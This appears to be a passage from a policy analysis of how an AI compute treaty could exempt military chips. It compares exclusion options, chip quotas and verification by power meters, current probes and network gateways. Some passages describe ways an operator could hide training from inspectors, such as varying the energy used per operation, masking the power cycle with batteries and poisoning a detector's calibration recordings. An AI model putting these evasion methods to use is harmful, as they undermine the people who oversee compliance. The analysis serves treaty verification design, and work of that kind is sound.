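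Suppose first that the agreement excludes military AI completely, as the EU's AI Act does. The government would not have had to declare the chips. Inspectors would probably still know that the data centre existed. It would draw about 100 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, and they cite a satellite-image classifier that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. But inspectors would have no right to ask what the chips were doing.

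A complete exclusion would also weaken the search for illegal civilian sites, because a government caught with a hidden data centre could say it was military. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times the number in this case.

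Under a clause copied from paragraph 14, the government would notify the agency, promise not to use the exempt chips to exceed the limit, and negotiate an arrangement. It would report the number and type of chips it had withdrawn, so inspectors could do the calculation above. By day 29 they would know that the army could have crossed the limit, but they could not find out whether it had. When the chips came back, inspectors could match them to the original report, but the army would keep its models. If it later gave one to a company, the agreement would apply to that model again, but inspectors would not know that the model existed.

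The limited exemption would release only 1,500 of the 100,000 chips, for one year. Even if they ran at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic for the whole year, they would perform

1,500 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million = 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just under the limit. At 40 per cent use in 16-bit arithmetic the figure is 1.9 × 10²⁵. Inspectors could therefore rule out a complete run above the limit without entering the site, provided that they had counted the chips correctly and nobody had connected others. The army could still use the remaining 98,500 chips for military work, but under inspection, perhaps with the lighter physical access that Scher and colleagues allow at sensitive sites.

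The clause needs a running total because an army can save a half-trained model and continue training it the next year. Two years at full speed would bring the total to 1.9 × 10²⁶. The clause would carry the total over at each renewal and count all unexplained work as training. A government that wanted a second year would have to show that the chips had done less or had mostly run finished models. If it preferred to keep that secret, it would have to accept a smaller quota.

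| | Complete exclusion | Copy of paragraph 14 | Limited exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips outside inspection | 100,000, plus any the army adds | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| Operations in a year at 40 per cent use | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| What inspectors know | Probably that a large data centre exists | Number and type of chips, and when they left inspection | The same, plus each chip's location and the most the chips could have computed |
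| Can they rule out a run above the limit? | No | No | Yes for the first year, for a model that starts there |
| What they still do not know | What the chips do and which models exist | What the chips do and which models exist | What the models are for and how capable they are |

The limited exemption would not stop a government from hiding chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the government took care to conceal them, though they think the upper end would be difficult. But any such site would clearly breach the agreement, because the government could no longer claim that the army was entitled to it.

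### Could power meters replace the quota?

A government that wanted all 100,000 chips exempt might offer to put power meters on the site instead. The agreement would then rely on the meters to measure how much computing the army had done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power meters measure this poorly.

A meter records energy, but the energy needed for each operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, it varied by a factor of 13.5 depending on the number format, and by a factor of nearly two depending on the values being multiplied, with zeros using the least. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy than expected and use the rest for secret training, and the total will still match its declaration.

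Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared format. The share can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. It was 1.16 in the worst case and at least 0.41 under a schedule they constructed to match the expected energy use. It fell to 0.059 only under the strictest conditions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work at known chip settings. The table applies these shares to the invented case, where the chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month at full speed.

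| Evidence | Hidden share | Hidden operations in a month | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter, worst case | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 10 days |
| Power meter, constructed schedule | 0.41 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 28 days |
| Power meter with reruns and other checks | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 6½ months |

These times are rough because the measurements come from a single type of chip. The times also assume that the army did the work it declared. Even so, a meter alone could not enforce a limit on 100,000 chips. The strictest result also depends on rerunning the army's code, which the army would want to keep secret.

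### Can inspectors tell training from other work?

Power records are better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that follows the cycle even when its speed drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, using a meter that took only two readings a second.

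The best disguise tested varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87 per cent of the runs. In a small experiment, it also increased the computing needed for training by 93 per cent. A large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the cycle without slowing the training, so inspectors would have to put the meter between the battery and the chips.

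This method cannot show how large a training run is. The limited exemption allows small runs, so an alarm would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove a breach.

Sensors closer to the chips give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training from running a model and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was hardest to detect when it was disguised by mixing small updates to a model with ordinary use. Their main detector caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

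Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag anything else. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That approach might suit an army, because inspectors would not need examples of forbidden work. But they would have to trust the original recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. In a secret facility, inspectors might not be allowed to check what the chips were running during the recordings.

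Network monitoring could show what data enters and leaves the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all the data passing through a data centre's external cables. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing them to the inspectors. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

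For an exempt site, the gateway could help inspectors follow a model's training history from one place to another. Nobody has built it yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying models out on portable drives.

| Method | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Private estimates of who owns most AI chips | An international register with serial numbers |
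| Satellite search | Detection of sites above about 10 megawatts | Reliable detection of smaller or concealed sites |
| Power meter for the whole site | Suitable meters, and a method tested in simulation | A trial at a real data centre |
| Current probe | Tests on one chip at a time | Use on thousands of chips at a guarded site |
| Network gateway | A design based on existing types of equipment | The complete device |
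| Rerunning declared work | Research methods | A secure facility that both sides trust with military code |
| Metering inside the chip | Some built-in security features | Metering reliable enough for a treaty |

The last row follows *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which finds that on-chip metering does not yet exist "at governance grade". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as closer to ready because they need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The programmes would probably work less well in an army, where staff can go to prison for revealing secrets.

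Counting chips therefore depends less on new inventions than any other part of the limited exemption. The other methods could support the quota, but none is ready to replace it.

### Would the major powers accept it?

The United States and China might well refuse a limit on military chips. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement is evidence that the two governments can discuss military AI, but it concerns how armies use AI, so it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a limit on chips.

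A limit on data centres may still be easier to negotiate than rules for weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face "severe political challenges". For data centres, the Oxford Martin School's summary of the report says verification could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Governments could test some of the methods on exported chips first, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests.

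The quota could also let a government take 18,000 chips for a month instead of 1,500 for a year, for the same worst-case total. That might suit an army with an urgent project, but is far short of the 100,000 chips in the invented case. If the major powers insisted on a complete exclusion, the other negotiators should at least ask them to register their military chips. Registration would reveal little about the army's work and would stop governments from claiming that a hidden data centre is military only after someone has found it.

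### Would monitoring expose military secrets?

Some monitoring equipment could be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure of AI models, and even their weights, from physical signals such as power use. An army would therefore have good reason to object to a probe that took ten million readings a second.

Inspectors may not need that much detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one reading in 256 hardly affected their results, and the method for whole data centres needs two readings a second. The agreement could set a maximum rate and require the instrument to delete its raw data after giving a result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests fitting monitoring devices inside military data centres with no outside connection, so that only short statements of compliance would leave the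 site.

Even a simple power record could reveal a sudden rise in activity before a military operation, so an army could release its records several weeks late, much as a submarine's seal would hold its data until the boat was in port. The delay would be dangerous if inspectors relied on the power meter to stop a run on 100,000 chips, but it would matter much less with 1,500 chips, which would need more than a year to complete a run above the limit.

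### Would a quota legitimise a race?

Governments might treat the military chip quota as an entitlement and fill it, even if they would otherwise have bought fewer chips. They might also compete in areas the quota didn't cover. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the main naval powers scrap battleships, as a precedent for numerical limits. Those navies then competed in building cruisers, which the treaty restricted less. Under a chip quota, armies would probably compete to get more out of small models.

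That competition could be dangerous, and a quota on training compute would not prevent it. But a complete exclusion would also permit it, along with unlimited competition in large models. The quota is worse only than an agreement with no military exemption, which the strongest military powers are the least likely to sign.

Allies could also cross the limit together without any of them exceeding its own quota. Fifty governments with 1,500 exempt chips each would have 75,000 between them, and a training run divided among all these chips at 40 per cent use could cross the limit in about 39 days. The clause would have to ban governments from combining their quotas or passing partly trained models to each other, and inspectors could enforce that ban only by monitoring what left each exempt site.
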